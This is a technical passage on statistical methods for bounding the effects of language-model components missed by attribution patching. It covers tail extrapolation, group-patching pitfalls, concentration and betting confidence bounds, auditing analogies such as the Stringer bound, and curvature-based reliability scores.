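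### How far the largest effect can exceed the largest in the sample

Suppose that above a certain size, effects follow a power law, so the share of components with an effect larger than x is proportional to x^(−a). A smaller index a means a heavier tail. Effects ten times as large are ten times as rare when a is 1 and a thousand times as rare when a is 3.

The largest effect in a sample of s components is typically close to the size that one component in s exceeds. The largest in R is close to the size that one in r exceeds. Under a power law, the ratio between them is therefore about

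(r/s)^(1/a).

With an exponential tail, by contrast, the largest effect grows with the logarithm of the number of components, so going from 10,000 to a million components multiplies it by only ln(1,000,000)/ln(10,000) = 1.5.

These are typical factors, and an unlucky sample can do much worse. If the researcher knows a, the probability that the largest effect in R is more than t times the largest in the sample (for t of at least 1) is

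(r − s) / (r − s + s·t^a).

Setting this equal to α gives an upper confidence bound. In the running example, where r/s is 100, the bound at 95% confidence is 1,881^(1/a) times the largest sampled effect. The table below applies both factors to a sample whose largest effect is 0.04 nats. The figures are calculated, not measured on a model.

| Tail of the distribution | Typical factor | Typical largest effect in R (nats) | 95% upper bound (nats) |
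|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 10,000 | 400 | over 100,000 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 100 | 4 | 75 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

An effect of 400 nats is not realistic, so a tail with an index of 0.5 would have to end well before that point. The other rows are all plausible, and their bounds range from 0.07 to 75 nats from the same sample, so the bound depends almost entirely on the assumed tail. The guarantee that at most 298 components exceed 0.04 nats holds in every row.

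### Estimating the tail from the sample

A researcher who doesn't know the index can try to estimate it. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict floods higher than any on record, provides a standard procedure:

1. Choose a high cut-off u that only k of the s sampled effects exceed.
2. For each of these k effects, record the exceedance, which is the amount by which it exceeds u.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the exceedances. It gives the probability that an exceedance is larger than y as (1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ), where b sets the scale and ξ the shape.
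4. Extrapolate to the size that only one component in R should exceed, which is u + (b/ξ)·[(rk/s)^ξ − 1].

The procedure relies on a theorem that, for most common distributions, the distribution of exceedances approaches this shape as the cut-off rises. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with index a = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. If ξ is negative, effects have an upper limit.

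Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled effects exceed 0.004 nats, and the fit gives ξ = 0.5 and b = 0.002. About 10,000 of the million components in R should then exceed 0.004 nats, and the extrapolated maximum is 0.004 + 0.004 × (√10,000 − 1) = 0.40 nats, which agrees with the row for a = 2.

The extrapolation is imprecise because ξ is uncertain. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.15 here, so its 95% range is about 0.2 to 0.8. With the uncertainty in b included, the extrapolated maximum could be anywhere from about 0.06 nats, which would mean the search missed very little, to about 3 nats, which would mean it missed a component that can divide the correct token's probability by 20.

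Raising the cut-off makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves fewer exceedances. With only 25 exceedances, the range for ξ would run from −0.09 to 1.09, which includes both a tail with a hard upper limit and one so heavy that it has no finite mean. Lowering the cut-off narrows the range, but many of the added effects are ordinary ones that may not follow the shape of the tail.

### A test on prompts

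*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on language models, sampling prompts rather than components. It used a model's responses to at most a thousand prompts to try to predict how badly the model would respond to the worst of tens of thousands.

For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model produces a target output, such as a specific instruction for making a dangerous chemical. They converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores in the sample. They fitted a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts with higher scores, and extended the line to estimate the scores of rarer prompts.

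For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a p above 10^−8 and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 10^−6. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6. A straight line implies that it shrinks by another quarter each time prompts become ten times rarer, so 1 prompt in 10,000 should exceed 10^−4.5, and 1 in 100,000 should exceed about 10^−3.4.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000, the same ratio as in the running example, the success rate rose to 86%. When they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, the average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 when they fitted a line to the top ten.

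These forecasts are useful but are not upper confidence bounds. They were too low 34% of the time, while a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to the particular sample, and that a small sample may not reach the extreme tail. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checking which type of extreme-value distribution fits.

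Their prompts were also a favourable case. For each dangerous substance, one model wrote all the prompts from a single instruction, so the sample and the new prompts came from the same source. The components in R are more varied.

### When missed components differ from the rest

A component can end up in R because its effect is small or because AtP underestimated it. Most are there for the first reason, and their effects can't have a long tail, because AtP would have ranked any large ones highly and the researcher would have verified them. R can still contain large effects that AtP underestimated, but a sample of R consists mostly of components with small effects, so its tail can look misleadingly light.

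Suppose R contains a million components, and nearly all of them have effects that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.001 nats. The exceptions are ten attention keys that AtP missed because of saturation, each with an effect of 0.5 nats. A random sample of 10,000 components misses all ten keys about 90% of the time. When it does, the largest effect in the sample is about 0.009 nats, and extrapolating the exponential tail to all of R gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.017 nats, which is about one-thirtieth of the true maximum.

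Checking the fit wouldn't help, because the sampled effects do follow an exponential distribution. Someone who studied the 7,000 large weights in Llama-7B to infer the effect of deleting the super weight would have the same problem.

A researcher who suspects saturation can fit queries and keys separately from neurons, so that the bulk of the neurons doesn't hide a heavier tail among the queries and keys. But this works only if the sample contains some saturated queries or keys, and only for causes of error that the researcher has thought of.

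### Too few masks for each component

Group patching doesn't need a model of the tail, because it draws its masks from all the components. How well it tests a component depends on how many masks include that component, which is m·p on average. With m = 300 passes and p = 0.01, the average is three, but about 5% of components are in no mask (0.99^300 = 0.049). About another 15% are in only one, which gives a mean but no standard deviation.

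The Welch test is therefore undefined for about a fifth of the components. The researcher should give each of these a p-value of 1, which makes the bound for R infinite. Software that skips undefined values when taking the largest p-value would instead report a finite bound that covers only about four-fifths of R.

More passes solve this problem, but large components can still make the group effects cluster around a few values. Suppose the researcher uses one prompt pair and 10,000 passes. Two components in R have effects of +0.6 and +0.5 nats, and the others have a combined S of only 0.05 nats. The +0.6 component is in about 100 masks, and there is a 37% chance that none of these also contains the +0.5 component.

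When that happens, the smaller component adds an average of 0.005 nats (1% of 0.5) to the masks without the larger one and nothing to the masks with it, so the estimate for the larger component is about 0.595 instead of 0.600. Its standard error is only 0.0007, because the 100 masks look almost identical, so U(n) is about 0.596. A bound with a stated 95% confidence is too low about 37% of the time.

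The bound is wrong by less than 1%. If the other components had an S of 0.5 nats, as in the running example, their noise would largely hide the lumpiness, and the test would be close to its stated error rate. On a single prompt pair with additive effects, a few large components do more harm by widening the bound than by making it false.

The error can be much larger with several prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that matter only on a single clean prompt. Suppose a component has an effect of 3 nats on 4 of 120 pairs and none on the others, so its average effect is 0.1 nats. If S is 0.5 nats and there is no other variation between prompts, 5,750 passes should rule out effects of 0.05 nats with 99% confidence.

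The component is in about 57 masks, but on average fewer than two of them use one of the four pairs on which it matters. About 15% of the time, none of them does. The component then looks the same as one with no effect, so it passes the test. The bound of 0.05 nats is half the true value, and its error rate is at least 15% instead of 1%.

In general, if a component matters on a share f of the prompt pairs, the chance that the passes contain no trace of it is about e^(−mpf). To keep this below α, the researcher needs

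m·p·f ≥ ln(1/α).

In this example, f is 1/30 and ln(1/0.01) is 4.6, so the researcher needs about 13,800 passes at p = 0.01. At p = 0.03, the researcher needs about 4,600, which is fewer than the 5,750 already planned. But a larger p increases the bias from interactions and the noise from variation between prompts.

### Bootstraps and robust averages

The bootstrap adapts to skewed data better than Welch's test does, but it can only reuse recorded group effects. In the example with 120 prompt pairs, it would still clear the component in the 15% of cases where none of its masks uses any of the four pairs.

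The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty when only one pass has caught the effect. One group effect of 3 nats among 57 masks gives an estimate of about 0.053 nats. At least 95% of bootstrap samples will contain that pass three times or fewer, so the upper limit is about 0.16 nats. But if one rare event is observed, the expected number could be as high as 4.7 at the same confidence, which would raise the limit to 0.25 nats. When the tail index is below 2, the ordinary bootstrap doesn't give correct limits for the mean, however large the sample.

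Robust averages reduce the influence of extreme values. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, and a median of means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the results. They are a good choice on a single prompt pair. If effects are additive, including component n shifts every group effect by the same amount, I(n), so the researcher can compare medians as well as means. In the example with two large components, the difference between the medians would be close to 0.6 nats whether or not the two components shared any masks.

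A rank test is even better for a single pair. To test whether n has an effect of θ, the researcher subtracts θ from the group effect of every mask that includes n. If the effect is θ, the adjusted values have the same distribution as the group effects of masks without n. A test that compares the ranks of the two sets, such as the Mann–Whitney test, has the stated error rate whatever the shape of the tail. It needs no extra forward passes, but the researcher has to store the masks and rank the values again for each component and threshold.

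Robust averages are a bad choice when averaging over several prompt pairs, because the extreme values may be the effect the researcher is looking for. The component that matters on 4 of 120 pairs typically shows its 3-nat effect in about two of its 57 masks. Trimming the top 5% removes both. They also have little effect on a median of ten block averages, because they fall in at most two blocks. Either method would estimate the component's average effect as close to zero, so the researcher would clear it in most repetitions instead of 15%.

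## Can a sample bound the total of all missed effects?

The components a search missed may have a large total effect, meaning the sum of |I(n)| over all r components in R, even if no single one is important. We can estimate this total from a one-at-a-time sample by multiplying the average size of the s sampled effects by r. If 10,000 components drawn from a million have an average effect size of 0.001 nats, the estimate is 1,000 nats.

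This estimate is right on average, whatever the shape of the tail, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. In the earlier case, where ten components have effects of 0.5 nats each and the rest have none, the true total is 5 nats, but about 90% of samples give an estimate of zero and another 9% give 50 nats. The researcher therefore needs an upper confidence bound as well as an estimate.

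### Why an upper bound needs a cap

An upper bound on the total would also bound the largest effect, which a small uniform sample cannot do without outside information.

Bahadur and Savage published a general form of this result in 1956. Romano and Wolf (2000) explain in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that unless the possible distributions are restricted, no method can give a bounded confidence interval for the mean that is valid for all of them. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, covers the case relevant here, an upper bound on the mean of nonnegative values.

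Election auditors face the same difficulty when they check a sample of ballot batches. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) points out that one large error in an unchecked batch could make the total error arbitrarily large, so the audit relies on knowing in advance a limit on the error in each batch.

A researcher studying a language model needs a similar cap, B, on the size of any one effect, and only some metrics provide one. Effects on the probability of the correct token are capped because a probability lies between 0 and 1. If the probability on the clean prompt is 0.8, a patch can lower it by at most 0.8 or raise it by at most 0.2, so B is 0.8. Harmful effects on the negative log-probability have no cap.

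For the negative log-probability, the researcher can still truncate the effects by counting every effect above 1 nat as exactly 1 nat. This sets B to 1, so the sample can bound the truncated total. A count bound can then limit how many components have effects above 1 nat, but not how large those effects are. The calculations below use this 1-nat cap.

### Three bounds on the total

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. Write x̄ for the average sampled effect. With confidence 1 − α,

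total ≤ r·x̄ + r·B·√(ln(1/α)/(2s)).

In the running example, the square root is 0.0122 at 95% confidence, so the margin above the estimate is about 12,200 nats. The margin is the same whether the sampled effects are all zero or vary widely, because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the effects are zero and half are at the cap. Effects in R probably vary much less than that.

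An empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of low variability by measuring it in the sample. In the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009) prove in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*,

total ≤ r·x̄ + r·√(2v·ln(2/α)/s) + r·B·7·ln(2/α)/(3(s − 1)),

where v is the sample variance. If every sampled effect is close to zero, so is the middle term. The last term remains, because a sample with no variation could still come from a population with a few large effects. It comes to about 860 nats in the running example.

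The third method is less familiar. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler who tries to disprove each possible value m of the true average. With a cap of 1, the gambler starts with one unit of money, and each sampled effect x multiplies the gambler's money by

1 − λ·(x − m),

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − m). The gambler gains when x is below m and loses when it is above. The stake can depend on earlier draws but not on the one about to come.

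If m is the true average, each bet is fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is then at most α, so the target for 95% confidence is 20 units. A gambler who reaches it has either been lucky, which happens at most 5% of the time, or has been betting against a value of m that is too high. The upper bound on the average is the value above which the gambler reaches the target for every m.

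The highest permitted stake, 1/(1 − m), leads to a short formula. Each draw then multiplies the money by (1 − x)/(1 − m), and solving for the m at which the money reaches 1/α gives

total ≤ (r/s) · [ln(1/α) + Σ ln(1/(1 − x))],

with the sum taken over the sampled effects. If they are all zero, the bound is 100 × 2.996, or about 300 nats. For a small effect, ln(1/(1 − x)) is close to x, so the bound is roughly the estimate plus 300 nats.

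These margins assume that the sampled effects are practically zero:

| Components sampled, s | Hoeffding (nats) | Empirical Bernstein (nats) | Betting at full stakes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38,700 | 8,600 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 12,200 | 860 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3,870 | 86 | 30 |

Ten times as many draws cut the Hoeffding margin by only a factor of about three, but cut the other two tenfold.

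The three bounds rank in the same order when some effects are not zero. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sampled effects are 0.1 nats and the rest are zero, so the estimated total is 1,000 nats. The upper bound on the total is about 13,200 nats by Hoeffding's inequality, 2,130 by the empirical Bernstein bound and 1,350 by betting.

With full stakes, however, a single sampled effect at the cap multiplies the gambler's money by zero. The upper bound is then r·B, or a million nats, which the researcher already knew before sampling. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting the stake to a half or three-quarters of the maximum. On a sample of zeros, this raises the margin from 300 nats to about 600 with the half limit or 400 with the three-quarters limit, but the method can then recover from a large effect. The researcher has to choose the limit before seeing the sample.

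Betting also lets the researcher recalculate the bound after every patch and stop as soon as it is low enough. Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence of draws, so repeated checks do not raise the error rate, unlike when lawyers keep retesting a search. The inequality does not cover changing the search and starting a new sample.

### Sampling without replacement

The formulas above are for independent draws, which can pick the same component twice. Researchers would normally avoid repeats, since measuring the same component again on the same prompt pair adds no information. Hoeffding showed that his bound still holds without replacement, and Serfling tightened it by replacing s with s/(1 − (s − 1)/r). This lowers the margin by half a percent when the sample is 1% of R, and by 29% when it is half of R. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate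 Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) also describes versions by Bardenet and Maillard that adapt to the variance.

For betting, the gambler only has to keep track of what remains. If the average over all of R were m, the components not yet drawn would have an average of

(r·m − sum of the effects drawn so far) / (number of components not yet drawn),

and the gambler bets against this value instead of m. With full stakes and a sample of zeros, the gambler's money is exactly 1 divided by the probability of a clean sample. The margin therefore falls from 300 to just over 298 nats, in line with the count bound.

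*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) finds that the limiting width of the betting interval for sampling without replacement is never larger than that of an empirical Bernstein interval that uses the same bets.

### A limit on every method

Reducing the margin from 12,200 to 300 nats is a large improvement, but a better formula can't reduce it much further. Suppose a rule reports an upper bound U whenever all 10,000 sampled effects are zero. How small can U be?

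1. Take a population in which 298 components have effects at the cap, B, and the rest have none. Its total is 298B.
2. A random sample misses all 298 with a probability just over 5%, by the calculation behind the count bound.
3. Whenever that happens, the sample contains only zeros and the rule reports U. If U were less than 298B, the rule would be wrong in more than 5% of samples from this population, so it would not be a valid 95% bound.

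U must therefore be at least 298B. In general, no valid method based on uniform one-at-a-time sampling can report a total below about

(r/s) · ln(1/α) · B

from a sample of zeros, and betting at full stakes reaches this limit. A rule that adds some randomness to its answer can sometimes report less, but its average over samples of zeros must still be at least about 200B in the running example.

Shekhar and Ramdas prove a more general limit on how narrow intervals can be when sampling without replacement, and give a method whose intervals are within a constant factor of that limit. Their result covers populations with a fixed set of possible values and error rates that shrink quickly as the population grows, so it doesn't apply directly to a fixed error rate of 5%. The three steps above are enough for the case of zeros.

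Even with a clean sample, a limit of 298 nats leaves room for 298 missed components that would each divide the correct token's probability by e, although the average is only 0.0003 nats per component. To tighten the bound, the researcher has to draw more components, justify a lower cap on individual effects, or stop sampling uniformly, for example by drawing components with higher individual caps more often. If no effect could exceed 0.1 nats, the same 10,000 draws would bound the total at about 30 nats.

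### How auditors bound total misstatement

Financial auditors have worked on this problem for decades. They need an upper bound on the total amount by which a company has overstated its accounts, but they can examine only a sample of the entries, and most of those contain no error.

Their usual method, monetary-unit sampling, treats every dollar in the accounts as a separate item. The auditor draws dollars at random and examines the entry each belongs to, so an entry of $10,000 is 100 times as likely to come up as one of $100. The taint of a dollar is the fraction of its entry that is overstated. If the company recorded $100 for a sale that brought in $60, each of the 100 dollars has a taint of 0.4. The total overstatement is the number of dollars multiplied by the average taint. Taints lie between 0 and 1, so no dollar can add more than $1 to the total.

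The cap applies only to overstatements. An entry of $100 can't be overstated by more than $100, but the true amount could be any number of dollars higher. The negative log-probability also has a cap in only one direction.

Standard statistical methods fail when the sample contains no errors. The sample standard deviation is then zero, so a normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero. A bootstrap gives the same bound because every resample contains only zeros.

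The Stringer bound avoids this. Let P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on be the upper confidence bounds on the proportion of items with errors, given that the sample contains 0, 1, 2 or more of them. Sort the non-zero taints in the sample from largest to smallest as z₁, z₂, and so on. The bound on the average taint is

P₀ + (P₁ − P₀)·z₁ + (P₂ − P₁)·z₂ + …

If there are no errors, only P₀ remains, which is the count bound for a clean sample. If every error has a taint of 1, the formula gives the usual count bound for that number of errors. For smaller taints, the formula reduces the amount each error adds to the bound in proportion to its taint.

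The same formula works for components. Suppose two of the 10,000 sampled effects are 0.5 and 0.2 nats and the others are zero. At 95% confidence, P₀, P₁ and P₂ are about 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 divided by 10,000. The bound on the total is therefore 100 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.5 + 1.55 × 0.2), or about 418 nats, while the estimate of the total is 70 nats. Betting at full stakes gives a bound of 391 nats from the same sample.

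The justification for the Stringer bound is incomplete. Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound*, describe it as widely used and rather conservative in practice, but say that nobody had rigorously proved it correct or found a counterexample. But de Jager, Pap and van Zuijlen (1997), in *Facts, phantasies, and a new proposal concerning the stringer bound*, wrote that no counterexamples were available until 1994, which suggests that some had since appeared.

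Pap and van Zuijlen proved that, for large samples, the bound is conservative at confidence levels of 50% or more and too low at levels below 50%. No auditor would use a level below 50%, so this is reassuring, but it doesn't cover samples of ordinary size. Simulations suggest that the bound is conservative there too. A researcher who wants a proven guarantee should use betting instead, which also gave a smaller bound in the example above.

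*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts betting methods to audits of accounts whose entries have different values. The bounds remain valid when the auditor changes the sampling probabilities during the audit, and the auditor can stop once the interval for the misstated fraction is narrow enough. Like Stringer's method, these methods assume that an entry can't be wrong by more than its recorded value.

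### Patching all of R at once

Measuring the joint effect of R takes only one forward pass per prompt pair. If effects are additive, the joint effect equals the sum of the signed effects, so its size is at most the total. It therefore gives a lower limit on the total but never an upper one.

Suppose R contains three components with effects of +0.30, −0.20 and −0.10 nats. The sizes of these effects total 0.60 nats, but patching all three components together changes the metric by 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0. A joint change of zero therefore doesn't show that the search missed no effects.

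Splitting R into two groups can reduce the cancellation. If the researcher patches the first component alone and the other two together, the joint effects are +0.30 and −0.30, and their sizes add up to the true total of 0.60. If effects are additive, this sum never exceeds the true total for any split of R. It equals the total only if no group mixes positive and negative effects, and the researcher would need to know the signs in advance to arrange that.

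The joint effect is also a poor measure of the total when components interact. If patching any one of three components in a chain has an effect of 0.5 nats, and patching more adds nothing, the joint effect is 0.5 nats but the individual effects total 1.5 nats. Backups, such as D and E in the earlier five-component example, can instead make the joint effect large while adding nothing to the total.

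The probability metric gives a simple check for such interactions. Patching all the components that lower the correct token's probability can't take it below 0, and patching all those that raise it can't take it above 1. So if effects were additive for every group, the total could not exceed 1. If a one-at-a-time sample showed a total well above 1, additivity would have to fail for some groups. It might still hold approximately for small random groups, in which positive and negative effects largely cancel.

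Bounding the total requires a measure that has a cap. The probability has one, but because it must stay between 0 and 1, the effects can't add up exactly when their total is large.

### Estimating the sum of squares

Squaring the effects removes their signs. If effects are additive, the researcher can estimate S², the sum of the squared effects in R, by dividing the variance of the group effects on a single prompt pair by p(1 − p), as in the pilot for planning group patching. S is at least as large as the largest effect, because S² includes the square of that effect.

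With p = 0.5, the three components above form eight equally likely groups, with effects of 0, +0.30, −0.20, −0.10, +0.10, +0.20, −0.30 and 0. The mean is zero, so the variance is the average square, 0.035. Dividing by 0.25 gives S² = 0.14, which matches 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10². S is 0.374 nats, above the largest single effect of 0.30. The researcher learns that R contains components with substantial effects, even though their joint effect is zero.

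S also limits the total, which must lie between S and √r·S. Here the range is 0.374 to 0.648 nats, and the true total of 0.60 is near the top because the three effects are similar in size. But the range widens quickly as R grows. With a million components and an S of 0.5 nats, the total could be anywhere from 0.5 nats, if one component accounts for all of it, to 500 nats, if all the effects are equal.

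S is often a loose limit on the largest effect too. With S = 0.5 nats and all effects tiny, 10,000 passes of the group-patching test would rule out effects above about 0.038 nats. S is more useful as a quick check. If it is below θ, and the researcher trusts both the estimate and additivity, the researcher can conclude that no component in R has an effect of θ or more.

The estimate has its own sampling error, which heavy tails can make large. Suppose one component has an effect of 1 nat and the researcher runs 100 passes with p = 0.01. There is a 37% chance that no mask includes that component, in which case the estimate of S omits its effect entirely. With p = 0.5, it is almost certain that some masks would include the component and others would leave it out.

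If the metric has a limited range, the researcher can put a proven margin on the estimate. Maurer and Pontil show that for m independent values within a range of 1, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by more than √(2·ln(1/α)/(m − 1)) with probability at most α. For 10,000 passes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.0245. If the metric is the probability of the correct token, dividing this margin by √(p(1 − p)) gives a margin on S of 0.049 at p = 0.5 and 0.246 at p = 0.01. Both margins depend on additivity, which is least believable for the smaller one because it comes from patching half of R at once.

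Interactions can make the estimate too high or too low. The backup pair F and G from the earlier example would give an S of 0.87 nats at p = 0.5, although neither has an effect alone. That estimate is too high, which is the safer error. For the chain of three components, the estimate is too low. Seven of the chain's eight possible groups have an effect of 0.5 nats and the empty group has none, so at p = 0.5 the variance is 0.0273 and S is 0.33 nats. This is less than the 0.5-nat effect of each component in the chain.

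## Can the cheap scores make the sample more informative?

A uniform sample gives every component in R the same chance of selection, but the researcher already knows each component's type, layer and AtP score and can use them without extra forward passes. A survey statistician could divide R into groups and sample some groups more heavily, draw components with probability proportional to a measure of size, or sample the errors in the scores instead of the effects. Each method can make an estimate much more precise. Proving an upper bound is harder, because a low score does not prove that an effect is small. Figures below are illustrative calculations unless they come from a named paper.

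### Sampling some groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the researcher divides R into groups called strata, for example by component type or by range of scores. Stratum h contains r_h components, and the researcher patches a random s_h of them, one at a time. If their average effect size is x̄_h, the estimate of the total is

total ≈ Σ r_h · x̄_h,

with a standard error of

√( Σ r_h² · (v_h/s_h) · (1 − s_h/r_h) ),

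where v_h is the variance of the effect sizes in the stratum. For a fixed number of passes, the standard error is lowest when s_h is proportional to r_h·√v_h, so large strata with varied effects should get the most draws.

Suppose 20,000 of the million components in R are queries and keys at positions where attention is close to saturation. Their effect sizes average 0.02 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 980,000 average 0.0005 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the total is 890 nats. A uniform sample of 10,000 components estimates this total with a standard error of about 76 nats. Drawing 5,000 from each stratum, which is close to the best division, reduces the standard error to about 18.

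The count bound doesn't improve in the same way, because uneven sampling tightens it for the suspicious components but loosens it for the rest. If none of the 10,000 effects in the stratified sample reaches θ, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 10 of the 20,000 suspicious components reach it, and at most 585 of the others. With a uniform sample and the same result, the bound for all of R would have been 298.

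### Drawing in proportion to a cap

Instead of forming groups, the researcher can give each component n its own size measure, c(n), and draw it with probability c(n)/C, where C is the sum of the size measures over R. The estimate from s draws is

total ≈ (C/s) · Σ |I(n)|/c(n).

Dividing by c(n) compensates for drawing some components more often than others, so the estimate is right on average for any positive size measures.

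If each c(n) is also a true cap on the component's effect, the ratio |I(n)|/c(n) lies between 0 and 1 and plays the same role as the taint in monetary-unit sampling, with caps in place of recorded dollar values. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) refers to this method as sampling with probability proportional to error bounds and notes that it is common in financial auditing.

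True caps would make a small sample far more powerful. Suppose the caps over R sum to 50 nats and the researcher makes 10,000 draws in proportion to them. If every ratio is close to zero, betting at full stakes gives a 95% upper bound on the total of

(C/s) · ln(1/α) = (50/10,000) × 2.996 ≈ 0.015 nats.

Uniform draws with a cap of 1 nat on every component gave about 300 nats, or 20,000 times as much. The new bound also applies to the largest effect.

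*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives the matching formula for planning an audit. To have probability P of drawing at least one unit with an error, when the errors total M and their limits total E, the auditor needs

t = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − M/E)

draws. Setting P to 0.95, M to 0.015 and E to 50 gives 9,985.

The results have to be near zero relative to their caps, and the average cap in this example is only 0.00005 nats. Even an effect of 0.00004 nats would be too large for a component with an average cap, because if every such component had one, the total could be around 40 nats.

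With caps this tight, the researcher could bound the largest effect without random sampling. Patching the 10,000 components with the largest caps would leave only components with caps of at most 50/10,001, or about 0.005 nats, which is lower than 0.015 and holds with certainty. Random sampling is still better for bounding the total effect, because if all the caps were equal, the unpatched components could have effects summing to 49.5 nats.

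### Changing the probabilities during the audit

Shekhar and colleagues developed weighted sampling into a method that can adapt after every draw. Translated from transactions to components, it estimates m, the total effect in R as a fraction of C. If the researcher draws component n at step t with probability q_t(n), the result is

Z_t = |I(n)| / (C · q_t(n)).

The average value of Z_t is the part of m that the earlier draws have not yet found. For a proposed value of m, call this remaining part μ_t(m). The gambler's money then changes by a factor of

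1 + λ · (Z_t − μ_t(m)),

where a negative λ is a bet that the proposed m is too high. If m is correct, the bet is fair whatever probabilities the researcher chose, provided that every component with an effect had some chance of selection.

The ideal probabilities would be proportional to the effects themselves, because every possible draw would then give the same Z_t and one draw would reveal the total. This would require knowing the effects in advance, so a practical version uses the caps instead. In simulated audits with a mixture of large and small transactions, sampling this way stopped much earlier than uniform sampling, which required auditing every transaction unless the auditor also used the logical limits on what remained.

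Multiplying each cap by a prediction of the misstated fraction can improve the draws further. However, Shekhar and colleagues require a known limit on the relative error of every prediction used this way, and all the predictions in their test were within about 10% of the truth. AtP does not meet this requirement, since its score for the saturated key in the earlier example was 260 times too small.

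When the accuracy of the predictions is unknown, they use a control variate, which adds to the estimate a multiple of the difference between the drawn item's prediction and the average prediction under the current probabilities. They choose the multiple from earlier draws. The difference averages zero, so adding it introduces no bias. In their simulations, accurate predictions avoided many audits, and uncorrelated predictions came to receive little weight. This is a safer way to use AtP scores, but it still needs a cap on each effect.

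### Do such caps exist?

The caps from the metric are much too large. Even the cap of 0.8 on probability effects in the earlier example would sum to 800,000 over a million components. Useful caps would have to be small for most components and come from the model's internal computations.

The error analysis by Zhang and Wang suggests a possible source. Let δ be the change that a patch makes to an activation, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. H describes how the slope changes as the activation moves, including the response of all later layers. The true effect is then

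I(n) = Î(n) + ½ · δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

AtP provides the first term. The second corrects for curvature at the starting activation, and the remainder, Φ, covers changes in the curvature along the way. If L₃ limits how quickly the curvature can change along the patch, the remainder satisfies

|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃ · ‖δ‖³/6.

Adding this limit to the size of the first two terms combined would give a cap on |I(n)|.

The difficulty is finding L₃. Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by measuring curvature at the beginning, middle and end of each patch. With these estimates, the remainder bound held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. They acknowledge that each estimate is only a lower bound on the true L₃, and they don't treat L₃ as a constant one can compute in deployment.

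An audit needs every cap to hold, because the components whose caps fail could be the ones with large effects. *Checking election outcome accuracy* describes a similar problem in election audits. Its sample sizes assume that someone will investigate any suspicious-looking unit with an error above a fixed level, and it warns that audits overstate their confidence if this isn't done.

Even a reliable version of this estimate would save no passes, because measuring curvature at the end of a patch requires running the model with the component fully patched, which already gives the component's exact effect. The limits are also too large for the 50-nat example. On GPT-2, the remainder bound averaged about 0.0035 nats per head. At that average, the remainder bounds alone for a million components would sum to 3,500 nats. Neurons at single positions may well have smaller bounds.

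### Using curvature to choose suspects

Curvature can still indicate which components to patch. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Î(n)|),

which compares the curvature correction with the original estimate. A high score is a warning that AtP may be wrong. On 3,600 components and prompts in Pythia-410M, they flagged every estimate with a score above 0.3. This flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had such an error.

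These figures imply that about 1.8% of all the estimates were badly wrong but not flagged. At that rate, a million components would include about 18,000 with such estimates. Many of these components might have tiny effects, since the error is relative, but the score can't show that all of them do.

The saturated key shows why the reliability score can be more useful than the curvature correction. The key's true effect is 2.64 nats, but AtP estimates 0.010. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate only to 0.060, which is 44 times too small. But the reliability score is 5.0, far above the threshold, so a researcher who patched the flagged components would find the key.

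Computing the score separately for every component would take more compute than patching them all. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that a single Hessian-vector product, the calculation that gives Hδ, took about as long as 15 exact patches. Zhang and Wang describe calculating the product for all components at once, but each component's result then includes its interactions with the others. Random signs can make those interactions cancel on average, but they add noise. On Qwen3-8B, the typical noise from one random probe rose from about 6 times the curvature with 32 heads to 77 times with 1,152. This method is therefore unlikely to work well for a million components without many probes.

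### Sampling the errors in the scores

AtP scores can also improve an estimate of the total without affecting which components the researcher draws. The researcher adds up all the scores in R, then uses a random sample to estimate how far that sum is from the truth:

total ≈ Σ |Î(n)| over R + (r/s) · Σ (|I(n)| − |Î(n)|) over the sample.

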